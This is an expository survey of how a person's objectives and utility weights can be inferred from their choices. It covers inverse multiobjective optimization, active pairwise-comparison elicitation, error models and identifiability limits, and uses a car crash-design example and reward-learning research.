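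The planner agreed with four of the first six conclusions that the researchers drew from the weights. One of the two rejected conclusions was that planners care more about stock at the end of a production run than at the start. When the researchers let the weights vary over the planning period, this conclusion reversed, and the planner agreed with the new one. The researchers used the same plans both times and changed only the assumed form of the utility function.

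People also make decisions that are not optimal under any positive weights, such as building Thick when Light is better on every objective. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) argues that existing methods respond to suboptimal decisions by learning compromise weights. Kitaoka instead looks for weights whose best decision beats the observed one in every component. For the car, any weights that make Light the best choice would work. This could lead to a better car, but the weights would no longer be an estimate of what the company wants.

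### Inferring the objectives themselves

So far the analyst has known at least the general form of the objectives. Without that knowledge, a single decision reveals almost nothing. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that any single observed decision is optimal under some utility functions and weights. Bernreuther and colleagues explain that a whole front is much more informative because the same few objectives must account for every point on it.

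Gebken and Peitz (2019), in *Inverse multiobjective optimization*, use this to reconstruct objectives from a set of efficient designs. Their starting point is a standard condition. The gradient of an objective shows how fast it changes as the designer adjusts each thickness or other setting. At an efficient design that is not up against any limit, there are weights for which the gradients cancel out:

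α₁∇f₁(x) + … + αₖ∇fₖ(x) = 0

Here x is the design, the f's are the k objectives and the α's are nonnegative weights that sum to one. Gebken and Peitz take x and the weights as data and solve for the objectives, whereas an engineer usually knows the objectives and looks for x and the weights. They write each objective as a sum of simple terms, such as x₁, x₁² and x₁x₂, with unknown coefficients. The condition is linear in those coefficients, so the data points together give one large system of linear equations. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the coefficients that come closest to satisfying it.

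In one example with two objectives and two design variables, researchers reconstructed the set of efficient designs from 17 data points. After they removed two spurious pieces that the method had added, the reconstruction was accurate to within 0.004 everywhere, in a region about 1.5 units wide and 2.6 long.

A good match to the designs does not guarantee the right objectives. When Gebken and Peitz applied their method to 1,000 points on a circle, a family of objective pairs satisfied the equations. One pair did not depend on the first design variable, so the condition held across an infinite strip as well as on the circle. The method also requires the weights for each data point, which someone who sees only the designer's picks would not have.

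## How many chosen comparisons fix the weights

If a designer has a linear utility and never makes a mistake, 14 pairwise comparisons are enough to fix three weights to within 0.01. The program does this through *active questioning*, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. In *passive learning*, it takes whatever questions arrive. A method's *query complexity* is the number of questions it needs to reach a stated precision. This number depends heavily on who picks the questions, how the designer makes mistakes and what the program assumes about the utility function.

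### Halving the possible weights

With two objectives, the program only has to find the first weight, w₁, because the two weights sum to one. This weight lies between 0 and 1, so the program can test whether it is above 0.5, then whether it is above 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the first answer, and so on. To test 0.75, it offers one design that gains 0.1 on the first score and another that gains 0.3 on the second. The designer prefers the first design exactly when w₁ > 3w₂, which means w₁ > 0.75. Each answer halves the range, so seven answers make it 128 times narrower.

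Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, extend this to any number of objectives. The possible weights for m objectives form a shape with m − 1 dimensions, which for the car is a triangle. Their algorithm takes m − 1 perpendicular directions and deals with them one at a time:

1. Find how far the set of possible weights extends in the current direction.
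2. Place a plane across the middle of it.
3. Construct two designs that the designer would like equally if the true weights lay on that plane.
4. Ask which is better, and discard the half of the set that contradicts the answer.
5. Repeat until the set is narrower than 2ε/√(m − 1), where ε is the error to allow, then move to the next direction.

After the last question, the true weights lie in a box whose center is at most ε from every point inside it. Each direction takes roughly log₂(√m/ε) questions, so the total is O(m log(√m/ε)).

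### Thirteen or fourteen questions about a car

The designer from earlier gives the car's mass a weight of 0.6 and each crash objective a weight of 0.2. The program starts with the difference between the first two weights, w₁ − w₂, which could be anything from −1 to 1. Its first question offers two cars with equal intrusion, one 3.35 kg lighter and the other 0.46 lower on the deceleration scale. Each advantage equals 0.1 on the scores used so far, so a designer who picks the lighter car must have w₁ > w₂.

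The next question tests whether w₁ − w₂ is greater than 0.5. Because the weights sum to one, this is equivalent to w₁ > 3w₂ + w₃. The program therefore offers a choice between a car that is 3.35 kg lighter and one that is 1.38 lower on deceleration and has 2.25 cm less toe board intrusion. Our designer values the first car's advantage at 0.06 and the second's at 0.08, and picks the second car, so the difference is below 0.5. After seven questions, the difference must be between 0.391 and 0.406. Six more questions narrow the weight on intrusion to between 0.200 and 0.209. The program's final estimate of the weights is 0.597, 0.198 and 0.205, which is 0.006 from the true weights.

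Other designers may need one more question. The triangle of possible weights has sides of length 1.41 and a height of 1.22, and the box must be 0.0141 wide in each direction. One range must therefore shrink by a factor of 100 and the other by a factor of 87, and each takes at most seven halvings.

Any method that guarantees this precision needs at least 12 yes-or-no questions. With T answers, a program has at most 2ᵀ possible final estimates. Each estimate is accurate enough only for designers whose weights lie within 0.01 of it, and those weights form a disc with an area of 0.000314. The triangle has an area of 0.866, so covering it takes at least 2,757 discs. Eleven answers allow at most 2,048 estimates, which is too few.

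The same two calculations for other cases give these figures:

| Objectives | Halving, error 0.01 | Floor | Halving, error 0.001 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | 20 | 19 |
| 5 | 29 | 21 | 44 | 35 |
| 10 | 72 | 42 | 100 | 72 |

For the car, making the weights ten times more precise takes only six extra questions. Adding objectives takes more, but even ten weights need only 72 questions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, prove that for d objectives and an error of ε, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε) with any method, so halving is close to the best possible.

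Halving also does well on typical error, which is about 0.004 after 14 answers. Canal and colleagues derive a lower limit on mean squared error. Adapted to this triangle, that limit implies a typical error of at least 0.0025 after the same number of answers.

### Questions about cars that nobody can build

The program must be able to offer any pair that produces the required cut. Comparisons among the four cars in our table can sort linear designers into only eight groups, most of them far too wide for a precision of 0.01.

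*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) proves that a suitable pair exists for every cut if the designs can be hypothetical. The cut depends only on the difference between the two designs, so the program can add the same amount to both, or scale the difference, without moving the cut. Some of these pairs may be buildable, but there is no guarantee.

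Wei and colleagues use this freedom to fix a weakness in an older family of methods, which choose a convenient question first and accept whatever cut results. Successive cuts can then be almost parallel, and nobody has proved that the set of possible weights always shrinks to a point. Their own method makes its cuts at right angles. It comes with a guaranteed maximum, but a generous one: by their formula, 30 questions for three objectives at a precision of 0.01, and 801 for ten. (This guarantee is stricter than the one for halving, since every set of weights still possible must be within 0.01 of the truth.)

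The pair doesn't have to split the range exactly in half. Ge and colleagues allow the cut to miss the middle by up to a tenth of the range's width, so each answer still removes at least 40% of the range. The car example would then take at most 19 questions.

Zilberstein and colleagues study how people would balance six goals of the American system for allocating donor hearts, such as survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. They deliberately ask people to compare hypothetical combinations of outcomes, which may not match any feasible policy, so that the resulting weights remain usable if medicine or the supply of organs changes.

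Ge and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that artificial questions are hard to interpret, and Wei and colleagues note that people may find it difficult to choose between the options in the pairs with the simplest numbers. A question about an impossible car also has no engineering purpose and serves only to measure the designer's preferences.

### When the program can't choose the questions

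A program that learns passively may learn nothing, as Ge and colleagues prove with a simple example. Suppose that in every pair it is given, as with Light and Thick, one design is better on every objective. Even a million answers would then carry no information about the weights. A designer who cares only about mass and one who cares only about deceleration would give the same answers, but their weights are 1.41 apart, so any single estimate must be at least 0.71 away from one of them.

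The same program could still predict this designer's future answers perfectly if the new pairs were of the same kind. Ge and colleagues therefore treat prediction and estimation as separate goals. They show that when answers are error-free, passive learning can always achieve accurate prediction efficiently. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to the inverse of the share of wrong predictions allowed. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a program has estimated someone's weights accurately, because the questions may all have been easy.

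Most sets of questions are less extreme. With two objectives, if each question tests a value of the first weight chosen at random, with all values equally likely, the range of weights still possible after n questions has an average width of about 2/n. It therefore takes about 256 random questions to match seven chosen ones. With six objectives, Zilberstein and colleagues found that 250 random questions did not reach the target precision, while the better active methods took around 50 or fewer.

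That advantage depends on the designer's preferences staying fixed and fitting the formula. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who broke these assumptions. When people's values changed drastically partway through and the options had many features, active questioning did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because its later questions were based on answers that no longer applied. With few features, one of the two active methods recovered quickly. Active questioning also lost its advantage when the simulated person followed a decision tree but the program assumed a linear formula. These simulations covered moral choices, such as who should get a kidney, but an engineer who learns something about crash safety halfway through a session could cause the same problem.

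### Ranking a fixed catalogue

Sometimes a company has a fixed list of designs and wants to know how the designer would rank them all. A list of 100 designs contains 4,950 pairs. If any ranking were possible, identifying the designer's would take at least 525 yes-or-no answers.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, show that far fewer comparisons are needed when preferences have a simple structure. They represent each design as a point in d-dimensional space and assume that the person prefers designs closer to an ideal point. Linear utility is a special case. The number of possible rankings of n designs then grows like n²ᵈ, far more slowly than n!, so the minimum number of comparisons is about 2d log₂ n. For 100 designs in two dimensions, their exact count gives about 12 million possible rankings, and identifying the person's ranking among them takes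 at least 24 comparisons.

Their algorithm adds designs to the ranking in random order and requests a comparison only if earlier answers do not determine its result. When k designs are already ranked, the next one could be compared with any of them, but the chance that a given comparison is still undetermined is only of the order of 1/k². Each new design therefore needs about 1/k comparisons on average, for a total of O(d log n) over all n designs. In simulations with 100 designs, the number of comparisons never exceeded twice the theoretical minimum.

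Choosing pairs at random is very inefficient. To settle the ranking completely, the questions must include every comparison that separates the true ranking from neighboring rankings, and a random selection easily misses one. With 100 designs in two dimensions, a random selection must include about 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs to have even a 50% chance of settling the ranking.

The good result for chosen questions is an average over all possible rankings. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of the designs contain a ranking with n − 1 neighbors, each differing from it by a single comparison. A person with that ranking has to answer all n − 1 comparisons, or 99 for 100 designs. A program that could invent designs would avoid this problem, because it could cut the space anywhere.

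### What errors cost

Halving cannot correct a mistaken answer. If the designer with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 answers the first question wrong, the program discards the half of the triangle that contains the true weights. Its estimate will then stay at least 0.28 away from them, no matter how carefully the designer answers the later questions.

The obvious remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. Suppose each of the designer's answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Asking each of the 14 questions seven times takes 98 answers and gives a 96% chance that all 14 majorities are right. Even an ideal method would need about 22 answers, because at that error rate each answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information.

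Real errors tend to gather at near-ties, which greatly increases the number of comparisons needed. Ge and colleagues model a designer who adds random noise to the difference in utility between two designs. If the better design is ahead by g, the designer picks it with probability F(g), which rises from one half at g = 0 toward 1 as g grows. In the common logistic model, F(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g/s)), where s is the scale of the noise.

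Their algorithm again repeats each question. If the vote is clear, it trusts the majority and discards half of the set. If the vote is nearly even, it concludes that the true weights lie close to the cut and stops searching in that direction. The hardest case is a gap of ε/√(m − 1), just large enough to matter. Let p₀ be the chance of a correct answer there:

p₀ = F(ε/√(m − 1))

Telling such a designer from someone tossing a fair coin takes a number of answers in proportion to 1/(p₀ − 1/2)². Here is that factor for the car, with an error of 0.01:

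| Scale of errors, s | Chance of choosing Middle over Light, equal weights | p₀ | 1/(p₀ − 1/2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 50.2% | 320,000 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 51.8% | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 88% | 67% | 35 |

A designer with a scale of 1 is barely paying attention, and picks a car that is ahead by a full point of utility only 73% of the time. The last row is closer to how a careful engineer would choose.

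For 95% confidence in the result, the proof by Ge and colleagues also multiplies the factor by about 22 and then by the number of distinct questions. For the careful engineer, this comes to about 780 repetitions of each of the 14 questions, or 11,000 answers. The proof covers the worst case and is looser than it has to be, but nobody would answer even a small fraction of that many questions.

However, halving leads to near-ties, because each cut passes closer to the true weights than most earlier ones, so the two designs in each new question are closer in utility. These questions would be the best to ask if the designer made no errors, but with errors of this kind, they are the ones the designer answers least reliably. Scaling up the difference between the two designs widens the utility gap without moving the cut, but only as far as the objectives' ranges allow.

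For small gaps, the factor is roughly 16s²(m − 1)/ε². Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the number of answers needed, whereas it adds one question per direction for an error-free designer. The number of answers needed for passive learning also grows as 1/ε² if the errors follow a known distribution and the pairs vary enough. Ge and colleagues conclude that their active method needs far fewer answers than passive learning under logistic errors, but the formula in their theorem does not support a difference in how fast the number of answers grows as ε shrinks.

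### Repeating a question to the same person

Voting works only if the repeated answers are independent. That assumption is reasonable when many people each answer once, but one engineer who wrongly prefers Light to Middle will probably give the same answer five minutes later, from memory or to be consistent. Jamieson and Nowak call such errors persistent and point out that repeating the question doesn't remove them. If two rankings differ in only one comparison, and the person gets that one wrong, the program can't recover the right ranking.

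Their program decides between Light and Soft by asking about other designs that probably lie between them in the ranking. It asks how each of these compares with Light and with Soft, and counts a consistent pair of answers as a vote. This recovers an approximately correct ranking with a number of questions that grows like d log² n. The method works less well when two designs are close in the ranking, because few others lie between them.

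The program was tested on 100 sounds whose similarity people had judged. Its task was to rank the sounds by their similarity to a given one. Using two dimensions, it requested 14.5% of the possible comparisons, and its rankings disagreed with people's judgments on 31% of pairs. A two-dimensional model fitted with all the data disagreed on 23%. Most of the error therefore came from a model that was too simple or from inconsistent judgments, and the rest came from asking fewer questions.

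A program can also avoid repeating questions by keeping a probability for every possible set of preferences. Each answer lowers the probability of the preferences that make it unlikely, but excludes none of them, so later answers can undo a mistake. Canal and colleagues compared this approach with repeat-and-vote, using simulated people and data on 10,000 foods. Their methods were substantially more accurate after the same number of answers. Even random questions beat the voting scheme when the program analyzed the answers this way, so a good model of the errors mattered more than a good choice of questions. Near-ties still take many questions, and the guarantee on the number of questions contains a term for noise that grows roughly as the inverse square of the permitted error.

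Zilberstein and colleagues compared Ge and colleagues' error-free halving method with several others on simulated people with six objectives. It was among the quickest when the answers were perfect but lost the most accuracy when they were noisy. Their own method needed almost as few questions and had 30% less error under noise. They then tested this method with real people. The 26 who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74) to reach a nominal error of 0.05. The resulting weights correctly predicted 76% of each person's answers to ten further questions, so the true error may well have been larger than the nominal one.

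### When errors reveal the strength of a preference

Errors can also supply information that perfect answers do not. On the scores used so far, Light is ahead of Thick by 1.28 on mass, 0.49 on deceleration and 0.14 on intrusion, so every error-free designer picks Light. If errors follow the logistic law with a scale of 0.1, a designer who cares only about mass will practically never choose Thick by mistake, while one who cares only about intrusion will do so about one time in five. Given many answers from each designer, a program can distinguish the two by their error rates.

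As Ge and colleagues put it, a highly structured model of errors adds information to each question. The frequency of an answer reveals F(g), and anyone who knows F can then calculate the size of the gap g. Their impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out passive learning here. If the pairs are varied enough, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers.

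All of this extra information depends on the assumed law. If the program uses a scale of 0.1 when the true scale is 0.2, its estimate of every gap will be off by a factor of two. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that without any assumption about the shape of the errors, the frequencies may not even show which option the person prefers on average.

### Curves cost far more than weights

So far, two numbers have been enough to describe a designer's utility function for the car, or nine for a problem with ten objectives. Suppose instead that the shape of the utility function is unknown, even for a single objective such as intrusion. The first centimeters saved may matter much more than the last, so the program has to find a whole curve.

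*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a method for estimating utility curves that rise from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best, never get steeper and have a slope of at most L. In each question, the designer chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. If a designer prefers a guaranteed 10 cm of intrusion to a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, then 10 cm must have a utility of at least 0.6. After each answer, the method finds the outcome whose utility is still most uncertain and sets the odds of the next gamble to halve that uncertainty.

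Each question again halves the uncertainty, but at only one point on the curve. Chen and colleagues prove that on the order of (L/ε) log(1/ε) questions are enough to bring the whole curve within ε if the designer makes no mistakes. For a maximum slope of 2, their formula gives 886 questions for an error of 0.1 and 13,609 for an error of 0.01. An error-free car designer with a linear utility function needs only a handful more questions for the same gain in precision.

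Those guarantees are for one method, and a better method might need fewer questions, but not as few as log(1/ε). *Entropy of convex functions on Rᵈ* (2015) reviews a result by Bronshtein that the number of bits needed to describe a convex function of one variable with limited slope to within ε grows like 1/√ε. The same is true of concave functions, since they are convex functions turned upside down. Each yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so the number of questions must grow at least that fast.

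If the curve can bend both ways, the minimum number of comparisons is higher. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) shows that describing a function of limited slope takes exponentially more bits than describing a point in its domain. For an error of at most ε, a point on a line takes about log(1/ε) bits and the function takes about 1/ε.

Zilberstein and colleagues consider two people whose utilities can take any form, as long as improving on an objective never makes an outcome worse. They prove that finding the outcome with the highest total utility can require a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so they assume that utilities are linear.

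The small numbers at the start of this section therefore come from having few unknowns, and the utility doesn't have to be a straight line. Wei and colleagues also consider curves made of a fixed number of straight pieces that meet at known points. A curve with ten pieces has nine unknowns, as many as a linear utility with ten objectives, and their method again reduces the error by at least a constant factor in each round of questions.

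## What no number of choices can reveal

Even if the designer answered unlimited questions, parts of the utility function would remain hidden, because different functions can lead to the same answer to every question. A feature of the utility function is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, either exactly or up to some stated change, such as a change of units.

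### Order without size

With equal weights, a linear designer gives Middle a utility of 0.82, Light 0.80, Soft 0.53 and Rigid 0.33. Replacing each utility u with −1/u gives −1.22, −1.26, −1.89 and −3.00, which are in the same order. A designer who makes no errors would therefore answer every comparison the same way with either function. This is true of any *increasing transformation*, meaning any rule that always gives a higher result for a higher number. Economists call a utility function *ordinal* if only the order of its values has meaning, and *cardinal* if the relative sizes of the gaps between them do too.

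This ambiguity leaves the weights unchanged. Two cars that tie before the transformation also tie after it, so the designer would still trade about 1.5 kg of mass for a centimeter of intrusion. The program loses only the size of each preference, so it can't determine whether the step from Soft to Light is larger than the step from Rigid to Soft.

Which of the two functions a designer has makes no difference when choosing one car from a list, but it can matter when chance is involved. Suppose an untested manufacturing process is equally likely to produce Light or Rigid, while a proven one always produces Soft. Under the first function, the gamble has an average utility of 0.565 and Soft has a utility of 0.53, so a designer who judges gambles by their average utility would take the gamble. Under the second, the gamble averages −2.13 and Soft has −1.89, so the same designer would choose Soft.

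*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. A safe action is worth 0, and a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. The risky action is better on average if the prize is worth 11, and the safe one is better if it is worth 9. Someone who compares only the outcomes will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so even an unlimited number of error-free comparisons can't show which action is better.

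### Three ways to measure strength

In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, Debreu (1983) studies three situations in which choices can reveal cardinal utility: when the options involve chance, when the person's answers involve chance, and when the options have several independent parts.

The most direct way to learn a designer's utilities is to have the designer choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble, as in Chen and colleagues' method. Enough of these choices determine every utility once the program has chosen a zero point and a unit, much as a thermometer needs a convention such as Celsius or Fahrenheit.

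Several objectives can do the same job without any gambles. Suppose the designer's utility is *additive*, a sum of separate curves:

u = v₁(mass) + v₂(deceleration) + v₃(intrusion)

Linear utility is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Suppose the designer is indifferent between two cars of the same mass, one with 10 cm of intrusion and a deceleration of 7, the other with 8 cm and a deceleration of 8. Reducing intrusion from 10 cm to 8 cm then raises utility by exactly as much as increasing deceleration from 7 to 8 lowers it. If, at the same mass, the designer is also indifferent between 8 cm with a deceleration of 7 and 5 cm with a deceleration of 8, reducing intrusion from 8 cm to 5 cm raises utility by the same amount. The program has found two equal steps in utility by comparing each with the same change in deceleration, and it can repeat this to map the whole intrusion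 curve.

This technique is called *additive conjoint measurement*. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) traces it to Debreu's 1960 work and to a 1964 paper by Luce and Tukey that needed weaker assumptions. When the theory applies, the additive utility is unique up to its origin and unit. Each curve can have its own zero point, but all must share one unit.

The designer's choices can show whether the theory applies. With three or more objectives that matter, the main requirement is *independence*, which means that the designer's preferences over any group of objectives must not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. The Chebyshev designer violates independence. If a toe board 26 cm into the cabin is by far the worst shortfall, small changes in mass and deceleration make no difference to that designer, although they would matter if the toe board intruded less.

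With only two objectives, independence is not enough to guarantee an additive utility, so Narens and Luce add a requirement called the *Thomsen condition*. Let (a, p) be a car with level a on one objective and level p on the other. If the designer is indifferent between (a, r) and (c, q), and also between (c, p) and (b, r), they must be indifferent between (a, p) and (b, q). Every additive utility satisfies this condition, because adding the equations for the first two indifferences and canceling the terms that appear on both sides gives the third. The theory also assumes that a change in one objective can be offset by a change in another, and that no difference is infinitely larger than another.

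These theorems assume that the program can combine the levels of the objectives freely. *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets* (Wakker, 1993) warns that additive utility behaves differently when only some combinations are available, and that earlier work had underestimated the difficulties. A Pareto front is an extreme case. With two objectives, each design's first score determines its second, so almost any ranking of the front fits at least one additive utility, and usually many. Comparisons between designs on such a front therefore can't test additivity or determine the curves.

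Even a perfect additive utility does not determine the designer's attitude to gambles. The linear utility from the start of this section is additive and −1/u is not, so requiring additivity rules out −1/u. But a designer could still judge the untested manufacturing process by the average of −1/u, and none of their choices between cars with known attributes would show it.

### What errors add

The remaining way to learn the sizes of the gaps in utility is from the designer's errors. Suppose the designer chooses Middle over Light in 60% of trials and Light over Soft in 90%. Under the logistic law from the previous section, the gap in utility is s × ln(p/(1 − p)), where s is the scale of the noise and p is the chance of choosing the better car. The two gaps are therefore 0.41 and 2.20 times the scale of the noise, and the second is 5.4 times the first. The frequencies would be the same if every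 utility and the scale of the noise were ten times larger, so the data determine the gaps only relative to the noise.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that unlimited comparisons with logistic errors leave less uncertainty about the designer's utility function than unlimited error-free ones, but adds that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. A designer who errs in exactly 10% of trials, however much the options differ in utility, reveals only how they rank the options.

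The assumed distribution of the noise also changes the answer. With normal noise, the same frequencies imply that the second gap is 5.1 times the first. With Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values far more often, it is 9.5 times. Testing Middle against Soft could help to decide between the distributions, because Middle should win 93.1% of the time with logistic noise, 93.8% with normal noise and 90.9% with Cauchy noise. But the test assumes that the same distribution applies to all three comparisons, so it can mislead if the designer finds some pairs of cars harder to compare than others.

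### When the answers lead to the true ranking

If a program gives up on measuring strength and seeks only the designer's ranking, it can manage with much weaker assumptions. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, assume no formula for utility. Their program may adopt any ranking that fits the answers so far, provided it belongs to some broad class. They prove that its estimates converge on the true preference, whichever fitting ranking it adopts at each stage, if three conditions hold (along with a technical one that designs described by a few numbers normally meet):

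- The questions eventually include designs arbitrarily close to every possible design, and the program eventually compares every pair of the designs it uses.
- Every preference in the class is *locally strict*. If one design is at least as good as another, there are designs very close to the two for which the first is strictly better.
- The class is *closed*, so a series of preferences in the class can't approach a limit outside it.

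If the program's questions never include cars with more than 10 cm of intrusion, the answers may reveal nothing about how the designer would rank those cars.

Local strictness rules out broad zones of indifference. Suppose only intrusion varies, and the designer considers all intrusions below 5 cm equally harmless. When the program requires a choice between 3 cm and 4 cm, the designer always picks 3 cm because the smaller number looks tidier. The program cannot distinguish this habit from a real preference. In the extreme case, a designer who is indifferent among all cars could give any set of answers.

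Chambers and colleagues show that the third condition is essential. Suppose intrusion is scored from 0 for the worst car to 1 for the best, and the designer prefers higher scores. The program asks about many cars but never about the one that scores exactly 0. After any finite number of questions, it can adopt a utility that starts at 1 for the worst car, drops to 0 at a score just below the lowest one it has asked about, and then rises steadily to 1 for the best car. This utility fits every answer, yet it treats the worst car as equal to the best. More questions only move the drop closer to a score of 0. Whatever the true preference, there are locally strict preferences that fit all the answers at every stage and still approach indifference among all designs.

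Engineers can remedy this by having the program consider only preferences that respect an agreed order, as in Chambers, Echenique and Lambert's *Preference Identification* (2017), an earlier version of the work. The order might say that less intrusion is better, other things being equal, a rule that the utility with the plunge breaks. With suitable conditions on the designs, any preferences that respect the order and fit the answers then converge to the true preference. Utility functions are harder to recover. The program can choose a sequence of fitting functions that converges to the designer's utility, but other functions that fit equally well may not, even though the rankings they imply converge.

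Chambers and colleagues also allow for errors. The program draws its questions at random from the whole range of designs and adopts whichever preference in the class contradicts the fewest answers. The result converges on the designer's true preference if ties have zero probability and the designer is more likely than not to choose the better option in any pair that isn't tied. The method requires no information about how often errors happen or what causes them.

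That last assumption is mild, but it can fail. In the lottery example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the person chooses the option with the higher average utility less than half the time. If average utility defines the true preference, following the majority of choices gives the wrong answer, however many times the program repeats the question.

### Objectives that never vary alone

So far we have assumed that the program was given every objective that matters. Suppose the designer also cares about what happens to a pedestrian whom the car hits. If the program's questions leave out pedestrians and every car on offer would affect them in the same way, a designer who cares a great deal will give the same answers as one who doesn't care at all. The values of outcomes that never appear in the data can therefore be anything, which Skalse and colleagues call *masking*.

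An objective can also vary all the time and still be impossible to separate from another. Suppose that every member is made of the same steel, so the cost of the steel is proportional to its mass. After rescaling, each car's score for cost equals its score for mass. Here are two designers with linear utilities:

| Designer | Mass | Steel cost | Deceleration | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a light car | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
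| Wants a cheap car | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two designers will agree on every comparison and make the same pick from every front, because only the sum of the first two weights, 0.6, affects the result. If the program models mass but not cost, it will infer a weight of 0.6 on mass for both designers. That weight predicts their choices well but poorly explains why the second designer makes them.

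The two designers disagree when a supplier offers aluminum. Suppose an aluminum version gains 0.3 on mass, loses 0.3 on cost and matches the steel car on both crash objectives. The first designer gains 0.18 in utility and the second loses 0.12. No one could have predicted this disagreement from data about steel cars, however much they had.

The same reasoning applies to any linear utility. If a change in the weights leaves the difference in utility the same for every pair of designs that the program can offer, no answer can reveal that change. In the steel example, moving weight from mass to cost is such a change.

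A program that can invent designs can distinguish a preference for low mass from a preference for low cost by asking the designer about a car that is lighter but no cheaper, even before anybody can build one. But the program must first treat mass and cost as possibly separate concerns. If nobody has thought of an objective, the program can only give the designer a chance to object.

### Which gaps matter for the decision

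Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because a program often needs much less than the whole utility function. Skalse and colleagues use this fact to compare sources of data. They study *reward functions*, which assign a number to each step of a task, but the idea also applies to a designer's utility.

They treat a source of data as a function f that takes the true reward function R and returns what unlimited data would show, such as the order of all the options. Two reward functions with the same f(R) are indistinguishable, so f sorts all possible reward functions into groups. A decision works the same way. Let g(R) be the thing that somebody wants to compute, such as the best option. The data are sufficient if

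f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In other words, the program may not know which member of a group is the true one, but every member leads to the same decision.

Here is how this works for a fixed list of cars, assuming that the designer judges gambles by average utility:

| Unlimited data | What remains open | Enough to choose the best car on the list? | Enough to choose between gambles on those cars? |
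|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's top pick from the list | Everything except which car is best | Yes | No |
| Error-free comparisons | Any increasing transformation | Yes | No |
| Error-free choices between gambles | Origin and unit | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons with logistic errors of known scale | Origin | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" in the last cell also requires the utility behind the errors to be the one that the designer applies to gambles.

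Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most sources is harmless for a system that has to find the best course of action in the same environment that produced the data. Error-free comparisons are the exception when outcomes are uncertain. They also prove that two sources reveal more together than either alone if each can distinguish cases that the other can't. For example, one set of cars might reveal only how the designer trades mass against deceleration, and another only how they trade mass against intrusion. If the utility is linear, the two sets together give all three weights.

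Using the same utility in a new setting is riskier. Suppose that in every car on offer, a bracket behind the toe board has an even chance of holding in a crash, and the designer chooses without knowing whether it will hold. The program can learn the average utility of the two outcomes, say 0.5, but not whether they are worth 1 and 0 or 0.6 and 0.4. If a better bracket then holds nine times in ten, its average utility is 0.9 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data came only from choices that depend on averages, the learned values may be essentially arbitrary wherever the odds change.

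Knox and colleagues describe a gap that affects which plan is best, even in the original setting. If a program also decides when to stop revising a car, and the designer compares stretches of its work with equal numbers of revisions, the comparisons can't distinguish a reward function that subtracts a point for each revision from an otherwise identical one that adds a point. The two functions differ by the same amount on both stretches, so the difference cancels out of every comparison, with or without errors. But a program that follows the second function will revise the car forever. In their experiments, the standard method of learning from comparisons did catastrophically badly in tasks of varying length unless they added a fix for this problem.

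The paper proposes assuming that people compare how far each stretch of behavior falls short of the best available decisions, rather than the total reward within it. Under this assumption, unlimited comparisons do identify the best plans, and the model predicted real people's answers better in the paper's tests. Whether the same answers identify the best plans therefore depends on the program's assumption about how people produce them.

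### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a program with no reliable assumption about how people turn their preferences into answers can't get one from behavior alone. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and errors. The program observes only the behavior, so even if it could predict what the person would do in every situation, it would still have to work out the two parts.

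For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects them. Suppose that our designer always prefers Light to Thick, Middle to Light, and so on. Here are four explanations:

- The designer wants good cars and chooses well.
- The designer wants the worst possible car and gets every choice exactly backward.
- The designer wants nothing and gives these answers by reflex.
- The designer wants only to give these particular answers, and does so perfectly.

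They all predict the same answers forever. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if the program can't narrow down the reward function, any plan it adopts could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Scientists routinely use simplicity to choose among theories, since endless theories fit any finite set of observations.

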